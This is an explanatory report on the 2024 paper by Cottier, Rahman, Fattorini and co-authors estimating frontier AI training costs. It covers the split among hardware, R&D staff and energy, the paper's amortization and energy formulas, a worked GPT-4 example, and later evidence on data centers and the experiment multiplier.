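# Hardware, staff and energy in the cost of training frontier AI models: the 2024 breakdown by Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and co-authors

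## What the breakdown covers and what it found

Frontier AI models are those that take the most computing power to train at the time of their release. Developing one requires thousands of accelerator chips (processors built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), the electricity to run them, and researchers and engineers who may spend months on experiments before starting the run that produces the released model. Companies seldom publish what they pay for these, so outsiders have to estimate the costs from the hardware that developers disclose, its market prices and the contributor lists in technical reports.

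In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (May 2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and split each total into hardware, research staff and energy. Hardware accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the total, staff for 29% to 49%, and energy for no more than 6%.

The first version had five authors, from Stanford University and from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that studies where AI is heading. A revised version of February 2025 added a sixth, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, whom the others had earlier thanked for feedback. A grant from the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), funded the work. Loredana Fattorini, the third author, works on that report. She has a doctorate in applied economics (Stanford University,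 *Loredana Fattorini*) and is now listed as AI Index Research Manager (Stanford HAI, *Loredana Fattorini*). Neither version of the paper lists each author's contribution, so hers is unknown. TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*, a news report on the paper's release, named Ben Cottier of Epoch AI as the study's leader and credited the cost estimates to Epoch's researchers.

### Three measures of cost

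The paper's preferred measure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Cottier and colleagues add the electricity for that run to the amortized cost of the hardware, meaning the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. A company that buys a cluster of chips can later train other models on it or sell time on it, so charging the whole purchase to one model would overstate the model's cost. The revised paper applies this measure to 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released.

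A simpler way to estimate the cost is to multiply the chip-hours of the final training run (a chip-hour is one accelerator chip in use for one hour) by a cloud provider's price per chip-hour, which already includes electricity and networking. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary by the same researchers for Epoch AI, reports that this gives figures about twice as high on average as the amortized ones. The researchers consider the cloud figures too high for many frontier models, because the developers own their hardware or rent it on private terms.

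The cloud price is twice the amortized cost on average, but the ratio for a single model can be very different. GPT-4 is close to the average, with a cloud price of over $78 million and an amortized cost of $40 million. The cloud figure comes from Voronoi, a data-visualization site that took it from the 2024 AI Index. Gemini Ultra's cloud price was $192 million, more than six times its amortized cost of $30 million.

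Development cost is the paper's broadest measure. It covers all the computing that went into a model, including small test models, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. It also covers R&D staff cost, which is the pay of the researchers, engineers and managers on the project, including equity (company shares or rights to them). R&D staff cost excludes operations staff and data center employees.

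Estimating development cost takes much more work per model and requires a list of contributors, so the authors did it for only four models: GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020; OPT-175B, a Meta team's attempt to replicate GPT-3; GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023; and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google DeepMind's rival to GPT-4. The authors call this approach the most comprehensive of their measures, but they do not yet recommend it as the default because too little is known about how developers divide their computing and staff time.

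GPT-4 shows how one model can have several prices, all of them defensible:

- **$40 million** for the final training run, counting amortized hardware and electricity.
- **$90 million** for amortized hardware over the whole of development. The increase comes from the experiment multiplier, the ratio of all computing used in development to that of the final run, which the authors put at about 2.2.
- **$800 million** to acquire the hardware, meaning the up-front price of the chips, servers and network.

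Someone has to raise the $800 million before training can start, so that figure is better for judging who can afford to compete and how much they could lose. The amortized figures are better for working out the cost of the resources used to train a model and whether its revenue can cover that cost.

None of these three prices includes staff. If $90 million of hardware makes up 47–64% of development cost, the range across the four models, then GPT-4's full development cost was roughly $140 million to $190 million. This rough estimate is consistent with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported by Fortune (2024), that training GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. The $40 million figure is not consistent with his remark, unless he was counting more than the final run.

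These sums now look small. By July 2026, the most expensive training run on record had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Two breakdowns that are easy to confuse

The paper contains two sets of percentages, which are easy to confuse in news stories because both list servers, interconnect and energy. The table shows both sets, with all figures taken from the revised paper.

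| Component | Final training run (average across frontier models) | Development cost (range across four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% | about 23–32% (calculated from the paper's cost factors) |
| Other server parts | 29% | 15–22% |
| Interconnect | 17% | 9–13% |
| All hardware | 90% (sum of the rows above) | 47–64% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| R&D staff, with equity | not counted | 29–49% |

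"Other server parts" covers ordinary processors, memory, the links between chips inside one server, and the seller's markup. "Interconnect" means the switches and cables that join the servers into one cluster. The middle column adds up to 99% because of rounding.

Each range in the right-hand column runs from the lowest share among the four models to the highest, using median estimates for each model. These ranges are not 90% intervals, which the authors give a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the uncertainty about any one model is much wider. Adding up the low ends or the high ends would mix shares from different models.

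The abstract gives no range for chips alone, so that entry is a calculation. In the authors' method a complete server costs on average 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it, and interconnect takes 19% of the cost of the cluster, which leaves 81% for servers. Dividing 81% by 1.64 gives 49%, so chips make up about half of hardware cost. Half of 47–64% is roughly 23–32%. The middle column gives a check on this: 44% is also about half of 90%. (A heading in the paper says that half of the cost of the final run goes to chips, which is true of the hardware but a little generous once energy is included.)

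Energy's share is 9% in one column but 2–6% in the other, mainly because staff pay makes the second total larger. The columns also cover different sets of models, so their figures would not match exactly even if staff pay were excluded.

The reported hardware share differs slightly between accounts of the paper. It is 47–65% in the first version and 47–67% in Epoch's summary. The ranges for server parts and interconnect are the same in both versions of the paper. They seem to come from the calculation behind the 67%, because interconnect, at 19% of hardware cost, reaches 13% of development cost only if the hardware share is about 66% or above. The difference is at most three percentage points, at the upper end of the range, and changes none of the conclusions.

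Mixing the measures causes a more serious error. Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* gives $192 million as the cost of Gemini Ultra and then says that staff made up as much as 49% of "the final cost". The $192 million is a cloud rental price for the final run and includes no staff pay, while the 49% is a share of amortized development cost. A reader who combined them would conclude that Google paid its researchers about $94 million for the model. Applying the multiplier of 2.2 to the $30 million final run gives about $66 million for hardware and energy over development. If that is 51% of the total, staff cost was closer to $63 million.

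Both breakdowns also leave out the data center beyond the cluster, its maintenance and personnel, the interest on any loan that paid for the hardware, and the cost of acquiring training data. The data center alone could be a large omission. In a May 2026 estimate from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60% of the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center. So "hardware" in the table means the computing equipment, and a company's own accounts would show a good deal of related spending beyond it.

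### Which component is largest

When counted as a single item, hardware is the largest cost for most of the four models. Epoch writes in its summary that AI labs spend more on compute than on staff, but that staff costs are "very significant".

The paper's abstract ranks the costs differently. It lists accelerator chips and staff as the most significant expenses, at tens of millions of dollars each, and server parts, interconnect and energy as "other notable costs". This ranking splits hardware into its parts but keeps staff as one category. Chips alone take about 23–32% of development cost and staff 29–49%, so staff pay roughly equals the cost of chips where the staff share is lowest and exceeds it elsewhere. For GPT-4, chips come to about $44 million, or about half of the $90 million in hardware. Neither ranking is wrong, but whether "chips are the biggest cost" is true depends on whether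 "chips" includes the servers and cables around them. Without those, the claim is false for at least one of the four models.

That model is Gemini Ultra, where staff account for 49% of the cost. Voronoi reproduces shares of 23% for chips and 15% for other server parts. Interconnect adds about 9%, which brings hardware to 47%, two percentage points less than staff. Energy accounts for the remaining 4%, so hardware and energy together slightly exceed staff, and the summary's answer still holds for this model.

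A two-point difference is far too small to draw conclusions from, and Cottier and co-authors think a staff share of 49% is unusually high for a frontier model. They suspect that their method overcounts the staff, since Google's report on Gemini lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little on it. The hardware was also cheap, because Google designs its own TPUs and so avoids the markup that other developers pay on GPUs, and because, they estimate, the chips had lost more than half of their value before training began.

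The value of those chips is a guess, because Google has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues settled on about $5,200 for each, between an estimated manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 that a GPU of equal performance would have cost. This choice affects the ranking of hardware and staff costs more than anything else in the Gemini estimate. At $12,100 per chip, with all else unchanged, hardware would make up about two-thirds of Gemini Ultra's development cost and staff 30%. At $2,200, staff would make up two-thirds and hardware little more than a quarter.

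Energy is the smallest component in either breakdown, and no plausible change to the estimates would make it the largest. But its small share of the cost doesn't mean that power is easy to obtain. Cottier and co-authors estimate that Gemini Ultra's cluster needed around 35 megawatts, and they warn that regulation and logistics may make power supplies of that size or larger a bottleneck, even for developers who could easily afford the electricity.

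## How to price the hardware and the electricity

To price the hardware for a training run, Cottier and colleagues first estimate what each chip cost to buy, along with its share of the server and network costs, and then work out how much of that value the run used up. They use a separate formula for electricity.

### From purchase price to cost per chip-hour

The authors start with the earliest known price of the chip. They multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by about 1.23 to cover interconnect, which gives the acquisition cost per chip. If they know the price of a whole server instead, they divide it by the number of chips inside and apply only the interconnect factor.

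Both factors rest on little data. The 1.64 is the average ratio of the price of a complete Nvidia server to the price of its eight GPUs, taken over three GPU generations: 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. An industry cost breakdown for the next generation, the H100, implies a ratio of about 1.4. The interconnect factor comes from Nvidia's reference design for an H100 cluster. The authors also apply it to Google's TPU clusters, though they are quite unsure that it fits. Because nearly every model gets the same factors, the paper's split of hardware into chips, other server parts and interconnect mostly reflects these assumptions and is not evidence of what any particular developer bought.

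Hardware loses value as better chips come onto the market. The authors set the rate of loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which earlier research found that GPU performance per dollar was improving. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after one year the hardware is worth 10^(−0.14), or 72%, of its original price. Its value when training begins is:

> Start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years between availability and the start of training)

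The run then uses up part of what is left. A decline of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year means that hardware is losing value at an annual rate of about 32% at any given moment (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). A year has 8,760 hours, so:

> Amortized hardware cost = start value per chip × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 × chip-hours

This straight-line version overstates the loss by about 4% for a run of three months. The authors accept the error because they can often estimate chip-hours without knowing how many chips a developer used or for how long. They do this by dividing the total number of calculations in the training run by the number one chip performed per hour.

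The formula spreads the chips' loss of value over every hour of the year, so the cost of a training run excludes time when the chips sit idle. The formula also leaves out any value the chips lost before training began. Both choices suit a company that keeps its chips busy with other work, but they understate the cost for a company that bought a cluster for one model and waited months to use it.

The energy formula is a simple product:

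> Energy cost = electricity price × rated power per chip × average draw × data center overhead × chip-hours

Rated power is the maximum the server is designed to handle, divided by the number of chips in it. Average draw is the fraction of that maximum the server uses during training, which the authors put at 75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs. Data center overhead is a factor that accounts for cooling and power distribution. It is 1.1 for the largest operators, such as Microsoft and Google, and 1.25 for others. The electricity price is the average industrial rate in the year the model was published.

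Using the chip's power rating alone would be a common mistake, because the rest of the hardware also draws power. Epoch AI calculates that servers built around Nvidia's more recent GB200 draw 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them, and that switches and other computing equipment outside the servers add another 14%. The paper's formula covers the whole server but appears to omit this extra 14%, which is a small error in what is already a small part of the total cost.

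### A worked example

The example below reconstructs a training run similar to GPT-4's. It follows the authors' method but is not their calculation, and some of its inputs are uncertain.

The number of chip-hours is the weakest input. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, an unsigned web page, reports that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the same duration. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days comes to 57 million chip-hours.

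Two rough checks give similar numbers. According to the same web page, the run used 2.15 × 10^25 calculations and the chips worked at about a third of their peak speed, which implies about 56 million chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to acquire, which would buy about 26,000 chips at the acquisition cost calculated below. Neither check is independent, since the first uses the same source and the second may draw on the same reporting.

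The timing is more certain. The A100 came out in May 2020, Cottier and co-authors allow 90 days for delivery, and GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so a 95-day run would have started about 1.75 years after the chips became available. The rated power of 0.81 kilowatts per chip, or 6.5 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, is an assumption. If it were wrong by a quarter, the electricity bill would change by less than $1 million.

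| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value at the start of training | $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | $17,400 |
| Hardware cost per chip-hour | $17,400 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760 | $0.64 |
| Electricity cost per chip-hour | $0.08 × 0.81 × 75% × 1.1 | $0.05 |
| Hardware cost of the run | $0.64 × 57 million | $37 million |
| Electricity cost of the run | $0.053 × 57 million | $3 million |

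The total of about $40 million matches the published estimate for GPT-4, so the example probably follows the method correctly, but the match is little evidence that the inputs are right.

The example also shows why energy is such a small part of the cost. Running one of these chips for a year, with its share of the server and cooling, would take about $470 of electricity, while the hardware would lose about $5,600 of its value. Electricity would have to cost almost a dollar per kilowatt-hour, twelve times the price in the example, for the two to be equal.

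Energy makes up about 8% of the cost of this run, a share that depends partly on the age of the chips. With brand-new A100s, hardware would cost $1.13 per chip-hour and energy's share would be less than 5%. The number of chip-hours doesn't change the share, because it multiplies both costs equally. Even a large error in the estimated length of a run therefore doesn't affect the split between hardware and energy, though it makes the total wrong and can distort the split between hardware and staff.

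### How much depreciation matters

The choice of depreciation rate has a limited effect on the estimated cost. A faster rate lowers the value of the hardware when training begins but raises the fraction of that value that the run uses up, and these effects partly cancel. When Cottier and colleagues tried a rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, their cost estimates fell by 15% on average. A rate of 0.18 raised them by 10%, and an extreme rate of 0.3 raised them by 30%. In the worked example, where the chips are 1.75 years old, changing the rate could raise the hardware cost by at most 15%.

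Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a slightly faster rate based on more recent data: chip performance per dollar has improved by 0.17 orders of magnitude, or 49%, a year since 2023. Using this rate would raise the hardware cost in the example from $37 million to about $39 million.

The assumption of a smooth decline is more doubtful. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A cluster probably holds its value better than the formula implies until the next generation arrives, then loses a lot of value quickly.

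The paper's own prices suggest a similar problem. It lists an A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a drop of 17%, but its formula cuts the hardware's value by 43% by the time GPT-4's training begins. If the example started from the 2022 price with no further depreciation, the hardware would cost about $54 million instead of $37 million. Used chips should sell for less than new ones, so $54 million is probably too high, but the difference of about 46% is larger than the average change in any of the paper's tests of the depreciation rate, including the extreme one.

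Hardware failures are a smaller concern. BigScience, the research collaboration that developed the open language model BLOOM, had one or two chip failures a week in a cluster of 384 A100s. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted at least 3.7 years, and Cottier and co-authors expect Nvidia to repair or replace faulty chips under warranty.

### Pricing chips that were not for sale

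Google was not yet selling its TPUs when Cottier and colleagues wrote their paper, so they derived their figure of $5,200 per chip from a low and a high estimate of what each one cost Google.

The low estimate for Google's TPU v4, about $2,200 per chip, is a manufacturing cost. Cottier and co-authors started with an estimated $8,665 per chip to make an Nvidia H100 cluster, adjusted it for the TPU's lower performance and earlier date, and divided by 1.64 to remove the cost of the rest of the server. The result is probably too low because it ignores the cost of designing the chip, Google's smaller production volume, and the expense of working with Broadcom, its design partner. The high estimate is the $12,100 price of an equivalent GPU, which includes a markup that Google does not pay.

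The $5,200 is the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. Each estimate differs from it by a factor of about 2.3. An ordinary average would be about $7,200. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice when two estimates differ by a large factor, but no evidence suggests that the true cost is near the middle.

Better evidence of TPU prices may now become available. In April 2026 Google announced that it would sell TPUs to a "select group of customers" (9to5Google, 2026), and Epoch AI notes that direct sales have since begun. A sale price would give the hardware cost for a customer who trains a model on purchased TPUs, but it would be too high for Google's own models because it includes Google's profit. Epoch AI instead prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, estimated as the cost of components plus the partners' margin.

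Memory is now the largest of those components. It made up 63% of component costs for AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The silicon that performs the calculations made up only 13%. These are shares of what chip designers pay for parts, so they don't directly measure the price an AI developer pays for a finished GPU. But they matter for a manufacturing estimate like the paper's, which scales cost by computing performance and would miss a rise in memory prices.

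### How accurate the estimates are

To combine these uncertainties, Cottier and colleagues ran a simulation that recalculated the cost many times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. The 90% interval for amortized hardware and energy runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. GPT-4's central estimate is $40 million, so its cost could plausibly be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million.

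Chip-hours and chip prices cause most of the uncertainty. Cottier and co-authors consider their chip-hours accurate to within a factor of three, GPU prices to within a factor of two and TPU prices to within a factor of four. The estimate of acquisition cost depends on fewer inputs and is accurate to within a factor of two for GPUs.

Energy remains a small share of the cost even with errors of this size. It would make up 14% of the cost of the run in the worked example if the hardware really cost half as much, and 4% if it cost twice as much.

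The authors could compare their results with reported costs for only two models:

- **BLOOM.** The project had a grant of €3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy. If cost followed energy use, the run cost about $1.2 million. The authors' amortized estimate is $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another, and their cloud-price estimate is about $2 million.
- **OPT-175B.** Meta's training log gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The amortized estimate is $0.7 million, which is 65% too low. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million is only 25% too low.

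Both amortized estimates are too low, though within the stated error range. The cloud price came much closer for OPT-175B, even though Cottier and co-authors consider it the worse measure for frontier models. One possible reason is that Meta's $2,500 was approximate, resembled a rental rate and covered more than chips, servers and cables. Cottier and co-authors suggest only that the hourly cost in the log was approximate or that the cluster cost more to run than they had assumed.

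The amortized figures seem more likely to be too low than too high, but two models are not enough to establish a bias, and a developer's reported cost is not always a good standard. Both models ran on A100s, so neither comparison tests the TPU estimates, which are the most uncertain.

### Adding the building

Epoch AI's May 2026 data center model includes costs that the formulas leave out, such as the building, the cooling plant, the substation and the cost of capital. In the model, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60% of the total cost.

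To compare the two kinds of spending, the model converts each purchase into an annual charge that repays the price, plus a return on the capital, over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI sets this charge at 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for buildings, which last longer. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, but this rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment stays useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if it stays useful for seven.

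The model's inputs also allow a second estimate of energy's share. One gigawatt of equipment running at 71% of capacity, with 14% overhead and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, uses about $0.59 billion of electricity a year. That is 7% of the annual cost, close to the 8% in the worked example, even though the model describes much newer hardware and includes the building. Across the range of hardware lifetimes, the share would be 4% to 9%.

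Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that each gigawatt of server power needs $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of everything else. (The total of $44 billion is higher than the $38 billion in the later model mainly because it counts only the servers' power, leaving out other computing equipment.) With annual charges of 24% on the hardware and 13% on the rest, the building and its equipment add roughly a quarter to the cost of the hardware. In the worked example, this would be about $9 million, three times the electricity bill. The 2024 paper's omission of the building therefore matters more than any likely error in its energy estimate.

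### A small bill for a scarce resource

Power is harder to secure than one would expect from the electricity bill. The cluster in the worked example would need about 22 megawatts, compared with about 35 for Gemini Ultra's. Cottier and colleagues found that the power needed for a frontier training run was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, and they projected that it would reach one gigawatt in 2028.

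Individual sites have already reached that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. The largest has about thirty times the capacity of Gemini Ultra's cluster. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site may also divide its capacity among many jobs instead of using it all for one training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

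Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, but that a shortage of grid connections has held back new data centers, so companies have turned to generating power on site, usually from natural gas. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the developer of that data center installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI is now building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its chips fully online.

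The data center model suggests why companies go to such lengths to get power sooner. Of the $8.5 billion annual cost, about $7.6 billion is a capital charge that the owner bears whether or not the chips are running. If a finished one-gigawatt site waits a month for power, the capital charge for that month is about $0.63 billion, slightly more than the cost of a year of electricity. A developer can therefore afford to pay well above the grid price for power that arrives sooner. Epoch AI assumes that the site runs entirely on grid power and expects that on-site generation would raise the facility's cost, so much of the extra spending would appear in a company's accounts as construction instead of energy.

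## How to count the experiments and the staff

Estimating a model's development cost from the cost of its final training run means applying the experiment multiplier to the computing, then adding the cost of R&D staff. Developers publish little about their experiments or staff, so the evidence for both is rougher than the evidence for chip and electricity prices.

### The experiment multiplier

To count the experiments, Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip-hours of the final training run by a factor drawn from a log-normal distribution with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. This distribution is skewed, and its median of 2.2 is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval (the square root of 1.2 × 4). The factor raises hardware and energy costs in the same proportion, so it changes their size relative to staff costs but not the split between them.

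The authors had four pieces of evidence for this range:

| Case | Evidence | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Smaller versions used 4.5 × 10^22 calculations, about 14% as many as the final run | at least 1.14 |
| BLOOM | Smaller models took about 63% of the computing | about 2.7 |
| OPT-175B | Its developers put the total cost at "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run | about 2 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | Experiments and training used computing in a ratio of 1 to 2 | at least 1.5 |

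GPT-3's figure is a minimum because it covers only the smaller versions of the model and none of the failures or other experiments. Meta's is probably low too, since "training" in that estimate includes some tuning and retraining. Cottier and co-authors treat the last three cases as more typical and settle on a median close to 2. They set the upper end at 4, higher than any of the cases, because they judge that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

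One reason to suspect that the range is too low for a frontier model is that the GPT-3 figure is based on calculations, while the cost formula uses chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A ratio of calculations therefore understates the ratio of chip-hours.

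The other reason is that OPT-175B was a replication of GPT-3, and BLOOM's developers could also learn from OpenAI's published work. A developer who already knows roughly what works can skip some experiments that the first one had to run, but the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had less earlier work to copy.

### From a list of names to a staff cost

The formula for staff is:

> R&D staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × annual pay × years of development

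Cottier and colleagues take the number of contributors from each model's technical report: 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini. The reports don't give the time each person spent on the model, so they assume a workload of 5% to 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%, or one day a week. For Gemini they set the workload by role, because Google's report groups its contributors that way.

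The authors estimate pay by averaging data from two salary websites. Levels.fyi provided the pay of Google software engineers from level 3 to level 8, and AI Paygrades covers researchers, engineers and managers at many AI companies. The resulting 90% intervals are $140,000 to $160,000 for base salary and $35,000 to $490,000 for equity. The authors multiply the salary by 1.25 to 1.4 to cover taxes and benefits. Total pay is between $210,000 and $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000.

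A rough reconstruction gives the same median. A $150,000 salary plus a third for overhead is about $199,000, and the geometric mean of the equity range is about $131,000.

For GPT-4, 284 contributors at 20% of full time are equivalent to 57 full-time staff. At $330,000 each they cost about $19 million per year of development. The workload is the weakest input, and the cost moves in direct proportion to it:

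| Average workload | Full-time equivalent staff | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | $5 million |
| 20% | 57 | $19 million |
| 40% | 114 | $37 million |
| 80% | 227 | $75 million |

Doubling the workload doubles the staff cost but less than doubles the staff share, because staff pay is also part of the total. A staff share of 40% of development cost, for example, would rise to 57%.

The yearly figure also lets us check the published shares. If staff made up 29% of GPT-4's development cost, the lowest share among the four models, and hardware cost $90 million, then staff cost about $40 million. At $19 million a year, that is slightly more than two years of work. Cottier and co-authors count development from the first experiments to publication, so work on GPT-4 would have had to start by early 2021. That is a possible but rather long development period.

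The skewed distribution may explain part of the gap. If the simulation draws a separate workload for each contributor, the total depends on the average workload rather than the median. In a log-normal distribution with these limits, the average is about 29%, which raises the annual staff cost to about $27 million and shortens the implied development time to about eighteen months. Anyone who reuses the method should decide whether the 20% describes a typical contributor or the team as a whole, because the choice changes the staff cost by about 40%.

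### Why equity matters

Without equity, Cottier and colleagues put the staff share at 19–33% instead of 29–49%, while hardware rises to 61–76% and energy to 2–7%. (One passage of the revised paper gives the staff share as 21–33%, and Cottier and colleagues gave 22–33% in the first version. The difference is too small to matter.)

The drop is large because equity accounts for about 40% of median pay. Equity also causes most of the uncertainty about pay, since the top of its range is fourteen times the bottom, while the top of the salary range is only 14% above the bottom.

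Equity is especially hard to value at a young private company. Cottier and co-authors warn that their pay estimate may be particularly unreliable for OpenAI in its early years, which affects GPT-3 most. An employee's stake might have looked nearly worthless when OpenAI granted it and later become very valuable. The researchers consider their figures a reasonable baseline, which is fair for a first estimate, but they took much of the pay data from Google, a mature public company whose shares have a market price.

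The lower staff share, which excludes equity, is better for estimating how much money a developer must raise, because paying staff in equity doesn't use cash. The higher share, which includes equity, is better for judging what the researchers' work cost the company and its owners. It is also the right one to compare with Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which includes stock-based pay.

### Credits as a measure of labor

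Cottier and co-authors acknowledge that a list of contributors is a poor measure of labor. Companies differ in whom they credit, so one that credits generously will seem to have spent more on staff than one that names only a core team. A list also gives the same credit to someone who spent two years on a model and someone who helped for a week.

Gemini is the clearest case of suspected overcounting. Cottier and co-authors gave the 428 people whom Google listed as "Contributors" a median workload of about 1%, but they suspect that they still overcounted Gemini's staff after reducing the workloads.

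But those 428 people can't explain much of the high staff share. At 1% each, they amount to about four full-time workers, who would cost $1.4 million a year, while Gemini Ultra's 49% share implies a staff cost of roughly $63 million. If the method does overcount, most of the excess must come from the other 513 people, whom the authors assumed to have done much more of the work. The low cost of Google's TPUs explains the rest of the high staff share.

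Cottier and colleagues found that the staff share of the cost changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and amortized hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million, so hardware cost grew about twice as fast as the number of contributors. Because they used the same pay and workload for both models, the staff share could stay stable only if GPT-4 took about twice as long to develop. The result therefore depends partly on an estimate of development time, and it is weak evidence that staff and hardware costs naturally grow together.

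The method leaves out operations staff, data center employees and the cost of training data. Including those workers would raise labor's share of the total, and including the data would lower the shares of hardware, staff and energy.

The four models come from only three developers and date from 2020 to 2023. Cottier and co-authors caution against extrapolating the staff share to later models.

### Later evidence on the multiplier

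Better evidence on experiments has appeared since, and most of it points to a higher multiplier. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared what three companies spent on computing for R&D with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models:

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about 10 |
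| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about 4 |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about 8 |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of calculations used to train each model, an assumed efficiency and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each spending period with models released about three months later.

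The error ranges are wide. MiniMax's result depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share spent on final runs falls to 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because the company's total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers mainly fees paid to outside computing providers and may omit hardware the company owns, in which case the true multiplier is higher.

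The OpenAI estimate is less direct because it relies on press reports of documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and $5 billion in total. That total is at least plausible, since Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from audited accounts that all of OpenAI's R&D expenses came to $7.81 billion in 2024.

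GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of OpenAI's final runs. Epoch AI assumed that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Values in the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the released models. If every input were at the top of its range, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion and OpenAI's multiplier would be about 4. That combination is unlikely, but it shows how uncertain the estimate of 10 is.

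### Why a company's ratio is not a model's

In the 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues wanted the experiment multiplier to cover only the computing that went into one particular model. A company's R&D computing also includes basic research, models that it never releases and early work on models that are still years away, so even an exact figure for company-wide spending would not give the multiplier.

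When a company's spending rises quickly, this year's experiments partly prepare for next year's much larger training runs, but the company-wide ratio compares them with this year's smaller ones. This raises the ratio further above the figure for a single model, and allowing one quarter between spending and release corrects only some of the error. But general research still has to be paid for, so a method that charges none of it to any model will understate what models cost. The company-wide ratio is best read as a high estimate for a single model.

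Measurements from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models and training methods, avoid this problem because they cover one family of models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded 1.49 million chip-hours for the final runs of Olmo 3 and 6.85 million for the experiments and failed runs before them. The multiplier is 5.6, well above the top of Cottier and colleagues' range. This figure excludes the 4.9 million hours the institute spent generating training data on a less powerful type of chip. Measured by energy, the multiplier is about 5.3 without this work and 6.3 with it.

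The breakdown by stage suggests that post-training is why the ratio is so high. In pretraining, where a model learns from a very large body of text, experiments took 68.5% of the computing, for a multiplier of about 3.2, which is within the range of 1.2 to 4. In each stage of post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason, experiments took more than 91%, for a multiplier above 11. The final runs in these stages are short, but developers first try many versions of the data, the rewards and the settings.

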